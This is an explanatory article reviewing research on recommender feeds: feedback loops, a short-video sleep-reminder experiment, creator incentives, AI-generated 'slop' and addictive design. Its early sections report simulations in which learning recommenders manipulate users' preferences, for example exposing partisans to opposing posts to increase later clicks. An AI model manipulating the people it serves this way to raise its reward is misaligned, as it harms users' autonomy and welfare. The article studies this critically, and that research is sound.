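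Training a system to maximize only the next click is an obvious safeguard, but it may not prevent the system from learning to pursue later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round, so a program that counts only the current round should always defect. Simple learning algorithms did so. But when the researchers trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, the programs often learned to give up points now for points later, because the selection process rewarded the foresight that the training rule was supposed to exclude.

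They then built a toy news recommender, designed so that seeing a topic raises interest in it and users return more often if they like what they see. Selecting among copies of the recommender made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Rotating the copies between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own influence, worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender. A platform that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its recommender scores best in long tests is also selecting among copies, so it could in principle change its users in the same way.

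*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions through its suggestions as part of a strategy for long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system can influence users' preferences and would gain more by doing so. A system exploits it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

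Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of their five simulated users starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Based on research into political polarisation, they assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisan users keener on posts from their own. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, showed mostly opposing posts in the second quarter, and showed posts from the user's own side for the rest.

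This can increase total clicks. Showing this user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones gives up about 2.4 clicks (8 × 0.3). The remaining 15 posts recover those clicks if the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post rises from 40% to 56%, and in the simulation it can rise as high as 75%. For the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, the algorithm recommended what the user already liked.

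However, a simple alternative earned similar rewards without tampering. It chose its first ten posts at random, then kept recommending the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the algorithm kept settling on the manipulative strategy even though a harmless one did about as well. The result also suggests that a platform might give up little by ruling out manipulative strategies.

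### Measuring and penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that before launching a recommender, platforms forecast how it would change its users. A platform would train a model on past records to learn how people's choices evolve, then use it to simulate the same people under the new system.

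Forecasting a shift in users' preferences doesn't show whether it is bad, since people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compare the shift with two reference points: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations, which they call "natural". They estimate how much users would have valued the items they ended up choosing if they had held each of these sets of preferences. A large gap in value is a warning sign. The platform can also add these two values to the system's training target, which penalises the system for moving people far from either reference point.

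They tested this on simulated users who become more predictable, and so more profitable, if the system moves them towards certain preferences. The scores below have no natural unit.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims at long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

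Long-term planning raised engagement by 31%, but it left users choosing things they would once have considered worthless. The system that aimed only at the next choice also shifted preferences, though less. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company would not, because it amounts to 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term system.

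The method also needs a realistic account of how preferences lead to choices, which is hard to obtain for real people. A random feed is a questionable standard for how preferences would develop naturally, and penalising every departure from it could block changes that users would welcome, such as discovering a new kind of music.

### Do deployed recommenders do this?

All these findings about preference shift and tampering come from simulations in which the researchers had built in the effect that the algorithm learned to use. They show that standard methods can find and exploit such an effect if it exists, but not how strong it is in real people or whether a deployed recommender has learned to change users' tastes because the change increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

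The conditions for a recommender to tamper with users' preferences do exist. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that uses reinforcement learning in recommendation, with significant gains in performance. But Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering requires knowing what the system would have learned if recommendations couldn't affect preferences, which nobody can observe on a live platform.

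Narrowing is easier to observe than to explain. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, which found that both the films recommended and the films users engaged with became less varied over time. But people's interests may also narrow without an algorithm. Researchers have used artificial accounts and users' own viewing records to test a separate question, whether real feeds lead people into rabbit holes of harmful material.

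### The sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A campaign meant to get people to go to bed provides unusually direct evidence of a feedback loop between users and a recommender on a real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform has more than 400 million daily users, and a typical user sees about 400 videos a day and spends roughly 1.8 hours in the app.

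Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for these users, which made a clip more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip, so the campaign directly changed at most about one in 400 of the videos in a user's daily feed.

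Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day. The two groups had been almost identical in the week before. During the campaign, 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

| Difference from the control group | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +6.9% in the first week, falling to +3.6% in the eighth |
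| Total time in the app | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear difference |
| Video viewing time | +2.71% | +0.9% to +1.3% for seven weeks, then no clear difference |
| Live-stream viewing | No clear difference | No clear difference |

If these users spent the platform's average of 1.8 hours a day in the app, the 2.18% increase would be a little over two minutes a day. These figures average over everyone in the campaign group, including the large majority who never received a clip. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a clip because of the campaign. That percentage is probably too high, because they divide the increase by the average late-night use of all users. The campaign showed clips only to people who were in the app after 1 a.m., so their normal late-night use must have been well above average.

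Users who never opened the app at night during the experiment showed no effect, as expected if the boost worked as designed. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower with the campaign, a borderline statistically significant difference. The reminder may have worked as intended for a few of them.

#### Did the algorithm learn from the reminders?

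Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender information it lacked. The recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and because it rarely showed them any, it collected too little evidence to correct the error. The reminders led people to watch the celebrities, and the system used their responses to change what it showed them after the campaign ended.

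Several findings support this explanation:

- **The mix of videos changed.** Games took up about 3.9% more of the feed than in the control group, relative to their normal share, both during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it. Anime and sport also gained, while news and books lost.
- **The changes followed a pattern.** Topics that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most.
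- **Users watched more of what they were offered.** The proportion of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every topic, including those with little connection to celebrities. This fits better matching within topics and counts against the idea that the clips had simply advertised celebrity content.
- **Live-stream viewing did not change.** It lies outside the recommender that the campaign altered, so a general increase in attachment to the app should have raised it too.

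The evidence is indirect because Luo and colleagues saw the changes in the feed but not the retraining itself. Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the extra use, but not how. People who stayed up later for some other reason, such as a new habit, might also have watched more games and so changed their own feeds. Oddly, celebrity content itself gained only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, much less than games. Luo and colleagues report that the celebrity share rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, as their explanation predicts, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

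Even if their explanation is right, the algorithm learned about tastes that users already had, so the experiment is evidence for the loop of exposure, response and retraining, not for preference shift or tampering. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being, and some users may have enjoyed a better feed. But the platform had launched the campaign to reduce late-night use, and a test that measured only whether people watched the reminders would have made the campaign look like a success.

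### What stops a loop

Boredom with a topic can stop a loop. Suppose that in the football example, every ten percentage points of exposure above half lowers football's click rate by one percentage point and raises cooking's by one. When football reaches 60% of the feed, both click rates are 11%, so the feed settles at 60/40 instead of filling up with football. This corresponds to k between −2 and 0 in Jiang and colleagues' model. Boredom with single items may not be enough, since Chaney and colleagues' users never choose the same item twice and their behaviour still converges.

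Exploration also limits the drift. A system explores when it shows some items to learn about them rather than because it expects them to do well. If the platform always splits 20% of the feed equally between the two topics and divides the rest in proportion to clicks, football levels off at about 66% of the feed. The added variety lowers the average click rate from almost 12% to 11.3%.

Exploration can also backfire when users' tastes change. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, adding a little randomness to the recommender with perfect knowledge sped up the drift, because it uncovered items that reinforced the user's interest even faster. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift.

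A steady supply of new items can limit drift in a user's interests by preventing the feed from showing any one item too often. In the same simulations, interests stopped drifting under the algorithms that kept exploring, provided the pool of items grew fast enough, but the recommenders with perfect knowledge still drove interests to extremes. The huge number of new videos on real platforms offers limited protection because new topics appear much more slowly than new videos. If a person is interested in football rather than in a particular match, a thousand new football videos still reinforce that interest.

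Finally, platforms can correct for their own influence on the data. Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms at least record what the system showed users alongside what users did. In a preliminary test, reweighting past observations to account for this influence made users less alike and better off.

None of these measures necessarily reduces the time people spend on an app. The sleep campaign was itself a form of exploration, and it seems to have made the feed more engaging by correcting a mistake. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately run such campaigns to discover what users want, but they acknowledge that this conflicts with using them to protect users' well-being.

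## How do ranking rewards change what creators make?

A feed can get worse even if the user's tastes and the ranking formula stay the same, because creators notice which posts spread and make more like them. If a cook's careful recipes get 2,000 views and a video of a burning pan gets 200,000, the cook has a reason to make more videos like it. As more creators do the same, users have fewer good posts to choose from.

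Ordinary A/B tests mostly miss how a ranking formula changes what creators make, because creators post the same videos to both groups of viewers and respond to their total audience. When only a few per cent of viewers get a new formula, creators barely notice it. If the formula encourages clickbait after a full launch, viewers in a holdout group, who still have the old formula, also get more clickbait to choose from.

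### Competing on quality and on tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a single recommendation. Each makes one item and chooses how much quality to put into it and how many gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline or an insult. Users like quality and dislike tricks, but both raise engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to do so. The platform drops any item the user would refuse and recommends the one with the highest score. A creator earns 1 for being recommended and bears the cost of production either way. In the simplest version:

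engagement = quality + tricks

user welfare = quality − tricks/t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here α is what the user gets from an item made with no effort, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and γ is the effort tricks take relative to quality, from 0 up to just below 1.

Suppose there are two creators, α and t are both 1, and tricks are free (γ = 0). A creator who makes an item of quality q can add up to q + 1 units of tricks before the user refuses it. Adding fewer loses engagement and saves nothing, so both creators add the maximum and the user's welfare is zero. They still invest in quality because the user accepts more tricks in a better item. Neither creator can settle on one level of quality, since the other could win by making a slightly better item. In equilibrium, each picks a quality level at random between 0 and 1, and the higher of the two levels averages 2/3.

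| What the platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When recommendations are random, creators have no reason to make an effort, but the user still gets plain items worth 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than random recommendations whenever all users are alike and α is positive. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that maximising engagement could push welfare to zero, but in their model the platform made its own feed harder to leave. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, competition between creators has the same effect.

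In the model, the average quality that users see falls when tricks take more effort, because creators spend effort on them that could have gone into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, which would spare creators the work of finding out how to game them. But higher quality does not always make users better off. If γ rises to 0.5 in the example above, the average quality of the recommended item drops from 0.67 to 0.14, while welfare rises slightly, from 0 to 0.08, because creators use fewer tricks.

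When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking can beat random choice in some cases. In others, ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement does, because creators who each target a narrow group of users invest little. The model also overstates how well random choice would do, since on a real platform it would mostly turn up irrelevant posts and spam. On the other hand, the model assumes that users can judge an item before they open it. Clickbait works because they can't, so real users' utility may fall below zero.

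Immorlica and colleagues used a survey of 1,730 Twitter users to test one prediction, that items with more tricks also tend to have higher quality. They measured tricks by how much anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of likes. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because an angry tweet could attract likes regardless of its quality.

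### How likes teach people to express outrage

The best evidence that people adapt to rewards also comes from Twitter. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users for *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and half about an airline forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked plane.

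The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage. They defined this as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They tested whether likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets on one day predicted more outrage the next day, adjusting for how often the user tweeted, how many followers they had, their recent outrage and the response to their other tweets.

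When the response to users' outraged tweets doubled, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. At that rate, someone who writes ten outraged tweets a week would write about one more a month, if the doubling lasted and its effect did not build up. The effect was weaker among people with a longer history of tweeting, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. It was also weaker in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common.

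These data can't prove that likes caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. In the first, participants read 12 tweets from a simulated network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. They had an incentive to collect likes, and outraged tweets got more of them. Among people who had read only neutral tweets, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% per round. Among those who had read mostly outraged tweets, the odds rose by only 4% per round but started at about five to one in favour of outrage.

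In the second experiment, half the participants received more likes when they chose neutral tweets, and they learned to choose them, so likes can encourage restraint as well as outrage.

The experiments show that people can learn from likes, but not how much Twitter users, who were not told to seek likes, had learned from them. The Twitter data also don't separate the algorithm's effect from the audience's. An outraged tweet may get more likes because the feed showed it to more people or because followers agreed with it. The study measured what people wrote, not how angry they or their readers felt.

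Creators also act on what they believe the algorithm rewards. In *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed creators who pin abusive comments to publicly shame the commenters, partly hoping that the algorithm will reward the controversy. According to research summarised in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), some creators who think that algorithms favour provocation turn to clickbait or conspiracy stories. Even mistaken beliefs about the algorithm can lower the quality of posts. Publishers raised similar complaints about outrage with Facebook after it changed its ranking in 2018.

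### AI content made for the payout

Many platforms pay creators according to their views or plays, and generative AI has made videos and songs very cheap to produce. Suppose a platform pays $1 per thousand views. A video that costs $50 to make needs 50,000 views to break even, but one that costs five cents needs only 50. An uploader can publish thousands of the cheap ones and rely on the recommender to spread a few of them.

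People often call the result "AI slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) argues that payment programmes help fund it. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, for instance, mainly rewards reach. As of August 2026, it required at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days.

In late 2025 Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos. It classed 104 of them (21%) as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. Kapwing repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026 and classed 294 of 500 videos (59%) as AI-generated, according to its *The TikTok AI Slop Report*.

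Each figure comes from a single account, so other new users may see much more or less. The TikTok count also included any video with obvious AI visuals, and viewers may enjoy some of those videos. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* calls the method transparent but subjective.

Kapwing checked 10,742 videos on the pages for popular TikTok hashtags. AI slop made up 57% of the videos in the children's category and about a third of those in science and education, health, and history, but less than 2% in fitness, music, and fashion. These pages are not personalised feeds, so the figures describe what is prominent under each hashtag rather than what a typical child watches.

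Channels that post only AI-generated videos can earn considerable money. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that Kapwing found 278 such channels among 15,000 leading YouTube channels. Together they had 63 billion views, and an outside estimate puts their combined earnings at $117 million a year, or about $420,000 per channel.

Kapwing acknowledges that only Google, which owns YouTube, can say whether new users see so much AI content because the algorithm favours it or because people upload so much of it. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the music streaming service Deezer was receiving 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day by April 2026, 44% of new uploads. Deezer's own *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) put the number at nearly 90,000 a day in October, yet these tracks made up only 1–3% of streams. Deezer excludes them from its recommendations.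 Large numbers of AI uploads therefore need not reach most listeners if the recommender does not promote them.

### How platforms changed what they pay for

YouTube has tightened its payment rules mostly by spelling out what they already covered. In July 2025, it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that the rule covers mass-produced videos. Its examples of what it won't pay for include AI-generated videos made from generic templates without the creator's own insights.

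In July 2026 it renamed the rule again and listed three kinds of unpaid content, as Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) reports:

- generic or repetitive videos
- "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, such as a series that keeps showing animals in exaggerated distress
- AI characters who pose as human experts on health, law, money or politics

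YouTube said the rules had not changed. The rules do not ban AI videos, and a video that earns nothing can still appear in the feed.

On 4 December 2026 YouTube went further with music, announcing that it would exclude fully AI-generated tracks from its subscription payouts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that the company said the money "should benefit the people who make the music". Hutchinson expects disputes over how much AI a track can contain before it loses payment. The streaming service Tidal had banned AI music altogether the month before, according to Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026).

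Enforcement against AI slop can also hurt human creators. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and began testing viewer surveys to identify slop. Creators who make their own videos but never show their faces complained that the crackdown penalised them too.

Payment rules also affect only part of what creators earn. The research firm EMARKETER forecast that platform payouts would make up about 24% of US creators' social media revenue in 2026 and sponsored content 59%. Channels that mass-produce AI videos probably depend more on payouts, since few brands would want to sponsor them, so the rules may affect them more than most creators. Kapwing ran its tests before the July 2026 wording, so they can't show whether it worked.

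### Do creators follow the algorithm or the audience?

A recommender promotes posts that it predicts people will respond to, so a platform can argue that creators are following their audience rather than the algorithm. The Twitter survey gives this argument some support. Among political tweets, anger correlated more strongly with likes in the chronological feed (0.14) than in the ranked one (0.09), although tweets in the chronological feed may also have collected likes through other people's ranked feeds. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites research on Reddit in which anonymous authors responded strongly to attention even when they had little prospect of money or reputation.

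Creators learn what audiences want largely from what the platform counts. The same audience may argue under one video and bookmark another to use later. The ranking formula rewards the first video's creator if it gives more weight to comments, and the second's if it gives more weight to bookmarks.

Ranking can also encourage better work. In Chen and colleagues' model, creators choose how much effort to put into quality, and the prospect of a larger audience makes them try harder. The most profitable algorithm may show a talented cook's videos to some people who don't care about cooking. Those people lose a little time, but the larger audience motivates the cook to make better videos for the people who do care. The platform may also pay its most talented creators in cash instead of giving them more exposure, which reduces the number of unwanted recommendations.

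This model is more optimistic than that of Immorlica and colleagues, mainly because creators can't use tricks and the platform can reward quality directly. If a platform can't tell quality from tricks, offering more exposure or money encourages both. Even without tricks, Chen and colleagues find that an advertising-funded platform can make choices that aren't best for viewers, because it values their enjoyment only to the extent that it can earn advertising revenue from it.

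Clear evidence that a ranking change led creators to do better work is hard to find. YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos eventually increased viewing time, but the test compared groups of viewers, so it could not show whether creators changed what they made. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* acknowledges that "big payouts entice bad actors" and announces a filter that stops recommending tracks from uploaders who use spam tactics. This removes the reward for spam, but the announcement gives no results.

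Audiences may limit how bad content can get. *Dream machine* argues that AI-generated content has to meet a minimum standard of quality because people won't tolerate anything below it. The users in Immorlica and colleagues' model have such a limit, since they refuse anything that would leave them worse off than doing something else. When creators can use tricks at no cost and the platform ranks by engagement, competition pushes the feed down to that limit. Kapwing found the most AI slop in the category for small children, who are also the viewers least able to judge what to refuse.

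## Do feeds keep people using them longer than they want?

Even a feed full of good videos can take up more of an evening than the viewer intended. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 survey of about 2,000 American adults in which more than half felt they used their smartphones too much, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. But people who say they want to cut down may not act on it, so economists have tested what people do when they get a real chance to.

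### How the features work

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song distinguish habit formation, in which using something now makes a person use it more later, from self-control problems, in which people use something more than they planned to. Addictive design, meaning features that make it hard to stop using a service, can affect both.

Infinite scroll removes what psychologists call stopping cues, such as the end of a page or chapter, which prompt people to ask whether they want to go on. Without these cues, people can continue with a flick of the thumb until they decide to stop. With autoplay, they don't have to do anything to continue. Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. A researcher quoted in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* considers that hardly enough time to remember why one opened the app.

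Notifications bring users back between visits. At first, users check the phone because it buzzes. After enough repetitions, boredom or waking up can be enough to make them check it. Over 70% of the people in the 2020 survey often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke.

Unpredictable rewards may strengthen the habit of checking a feed. Most checks turn up little of interest, but occasionally one turns up a message from a friend or a very funny video. Laboratory animals that receive food at irregular intervals keep pressing the lever for longer after the food stops, and slot machines pay out irregularly too. The comparison with feeds is plausible but hard to test, because any collection of varied posts is somewhat unpredictable.

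Personalisation can make each feature more effective. Suppose a viewer quits after three dull videos in a row. If half the videos are dull, the viewer quits after 14 videos on average. If better ranking reduces the dull ones to one in five, the average rises to 155. Autoplay holds people better when the next video suits them. A platform can also send notifications about the friends a user usually answers, at the hour they usually respond. Ranking also makes the occasional rewards for checking more frequent and better suited to the user.

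### Experiments on single features

The clearest result comes from *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), which randomly assigned 76 regular Netflix viewers to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days, and compared their viewing records with the previous six months. Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by 17 minutes. Viewers who turned it off paused about 24 seconds longer between videos, but they came back to Netflix just as soon as before. This fits the idea that autoplay makes people less likely to stop watching without making them want to watch more.

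The sample was small, and participants knew which setting they had, so some may have been more careful as a result. Participants also disagreed about whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its convenience. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song distinguish engaging features from addictive ones by what users would choose in advance. A feature is engaging if people enjoy it and would choose it again, even if it adds an hour of viewing, and addictive if they would rather not have it but give in to it in the moment.

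Notifications seem to matter less than people often assume. Sumter, Ohme and their co-authors (2025) logged the phone use of 205 people in a randomised trial. Turning notifications off for a week changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they spent on them. Perhaps a week is too short to weaken a habit that no longer depends on notifications.

*Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* examined people who started using TikTok. Among those who became heavy users, total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, or about half an hour a day, even though they spent less time on games and other social media. The increase was largest late at night. These users went to bed later and slept somewhat less, while light users showed no effect. However, the study grouped people by how much they used TikTok after joining, so it doesn't show how the app would affect a randomly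 chosen person. It also doesn't separate the effect of short videos from the effects of TikTok's ranking or endless feed.

### How much use comes from poor self-control?

In an experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured overuse across several apps at once. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded screen time. They counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so their "social media" category includes ordinary browsing.

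To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app, starting the next day. Someone who always stopped when they meant to would not need it. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used it, and the group's average app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

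The researchers then used an economic model to estimate how much people would use these apps if they had no self-control problems. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, so, in a simplified calculation, the 22 minutes that the limits removed correspond to a price of about $1 an hour (2.50 × 22/56). Temptation therefore acts like a discount of about $1 an hour that people receive only in the moment. Removing that discount permanently would reduce use, which would weaken the habit and reduce use further. The full model estimates a total reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

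The effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% is an estimate that depends on the model, whereas the 16% was measured directly. The 31% also includes use driven by anything that makes an app hard to stop using, including boredom and friends' messages, so it isn't the share caused by algorithms or addictive features. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became dominant in many feeds. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate.

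In the original *Digital Addiction* paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) conclude that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. This undermines the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that users know what a visit will be worth to them before they open the app.

People can overuse an app and still benefit from it. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year, for a total of $20.3 billion a year across all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, but these are mostly based on how much people would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it.

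### Do people feel better when they use less?

The largest study of this question, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), ran before the 2020 US presidential election. Working with researchers at Meta, the team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks off the platform. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

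The table compares the results with those of the bonus and limit experiment and an earlier deactivation study. The gains are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. The studies used somewhat different well-being questions.

| What people did | Gain in well-being |
|---|---|
| Left Facebook for four weeks (published 2020) | 0.09 |
| Received a bonus for using six types of app less | 0.09 |
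| Had access to self-set limits | 0.04 (not statistically significant) |
| Left Facebook for five extra weeks | 0.060 |
| Left Instagram for five extra weeks | 0.041 (not significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested) |

These effects are small. A gain of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. By comparison, psychological treatments improve emotional state by 0.27 on average, according to an analysis cited in the deactivation study. The bonus mainly improved concentration. People also reported losing sleep to their phones less often, but the bonus had no clear effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

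One reason may be that people switched to other smartphone apps, which took up most of the time freed by leaving Facebook and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram. The study therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with their substitutes, not with time away from the phone. Going without mobile internet removes more of those substitutes. Politis' *Switching Off Mobile Internet Shows Fast Gains in Focus and Wellbeing* describes a study in which most participants reported better mood, sleep and focus after two weeks without mobile internet.

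Averages may also hide larger effects in particular groups. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women aged 18 to 24, and the Facebook effect from people over 35, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons. They also studied only people willing to leave for $25 a week, and those people left while their friends stayed.

### The collective trap

Leaving alone can be worse than staying, even for someone who wishes the app did not exist. Suppose a student values four weeks under different conditions as follows, with a campus where nobody uses the app counting as zero:

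| | Everyone else uses the app | Nobody else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses it | −$25 | +$40 |
| The student does not | −$80 | $0 |

If the student quits alone, they miss the jokes and the invitations and fall from −$25 to −$80, so they would need to be paid at least $55 to quit. But they would pay up to $25 for everyone to quit together, because that would take them from −$25 to zero. If a researcher asked 100 such students how much they would need to be paid to quit alone, the researcher would value the app at $5,500, even though the students are $2,500 worse off in total than if it didn't exist.

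These invented values are close to the TikTok averages in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked American college students to choose repeatedly between sums of money and four weeks without an app.

| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if participating students at their university were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
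| Would pay for all participants, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for all to quit | 60% | 46% |

As the second row shows, the student in the example would gain $40 by going back even if everyone else had left. The same is true of every other student, so an agreement to quit would not last unless something enforced it.

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about map apps, which people can give up without feeling left out. Users placed a clearly positive value on everyone keeping these apps, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the results.

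The findings have several weak points. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the apps more. The researchers told students that a campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up, but no university reached that number, so nobody experienced one. When the researchers asked whether people would prefer a world without the app, 57% of Instagram users said yes but only 33% of TikTok users did, well below the 60% who would pay for a joint break. Some students may want a month off together without wanting TikTok to disappear.

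This trap would keep even a student with perfect self-control on the app, and a time limit would not help. The trap also gives companies a reason to make staying off the app more unpleasant, for instance by making it obvious who is left out.

Parents face a similar problem with phones, which the American "Wait Until 8th" pledge tries to solve. Families who sign it promise to withhold smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14, but the pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same school and grade have signed. Restricting teenagers one at a time can isolate them. In a British government trial, teenagers who relied on Snapchat to talk to friends felt the most cut off when they lost access, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*.

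### Is it addiction?

Economists can call a product addictive if it combines habit formation with self-control problems, but clinicians require more. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not recognise social media addiction. *When time slows down* lists six signs that researchers often use to measure social media addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, a need for ever more use, distress when unable to use social media, conflict with other people or within oneself, and relapse. Hours of use are not a reliable sign, because one person may have a problem while another who spends the same time online does not.

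Estimates of how many people meet the criteria for social media addiction vary widely. *Social media addiction* cites an analysis of many studies whose estimates ranged from 0 to 82%, with averages of 5%, 13% or 25% depending on how strict the criteria were. In *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction*, 18.3% of 720 students in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh scored above the cut-off on a common questionnaire. Such a score is not a diagnosis, and a lower cut-off can make addiction look widespread by counting ordinary heavy users.

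The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that "habit" describes most Instagram use better than "addiction" does. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) summarises their research. Among 380 American adults, 18% believed they were addicted, but only 2% met the criteria. In an experiment with 824 people, those who first reflected on their "addiction" to Instagram felt less in control and guiltier about their use. Using the label loosely may do some harm if it weakens people's confidence that they can stop. Suggested remedies for a habit include turning off notifications, though the trial with 205 people gives reason to doubt that this does much on its own.

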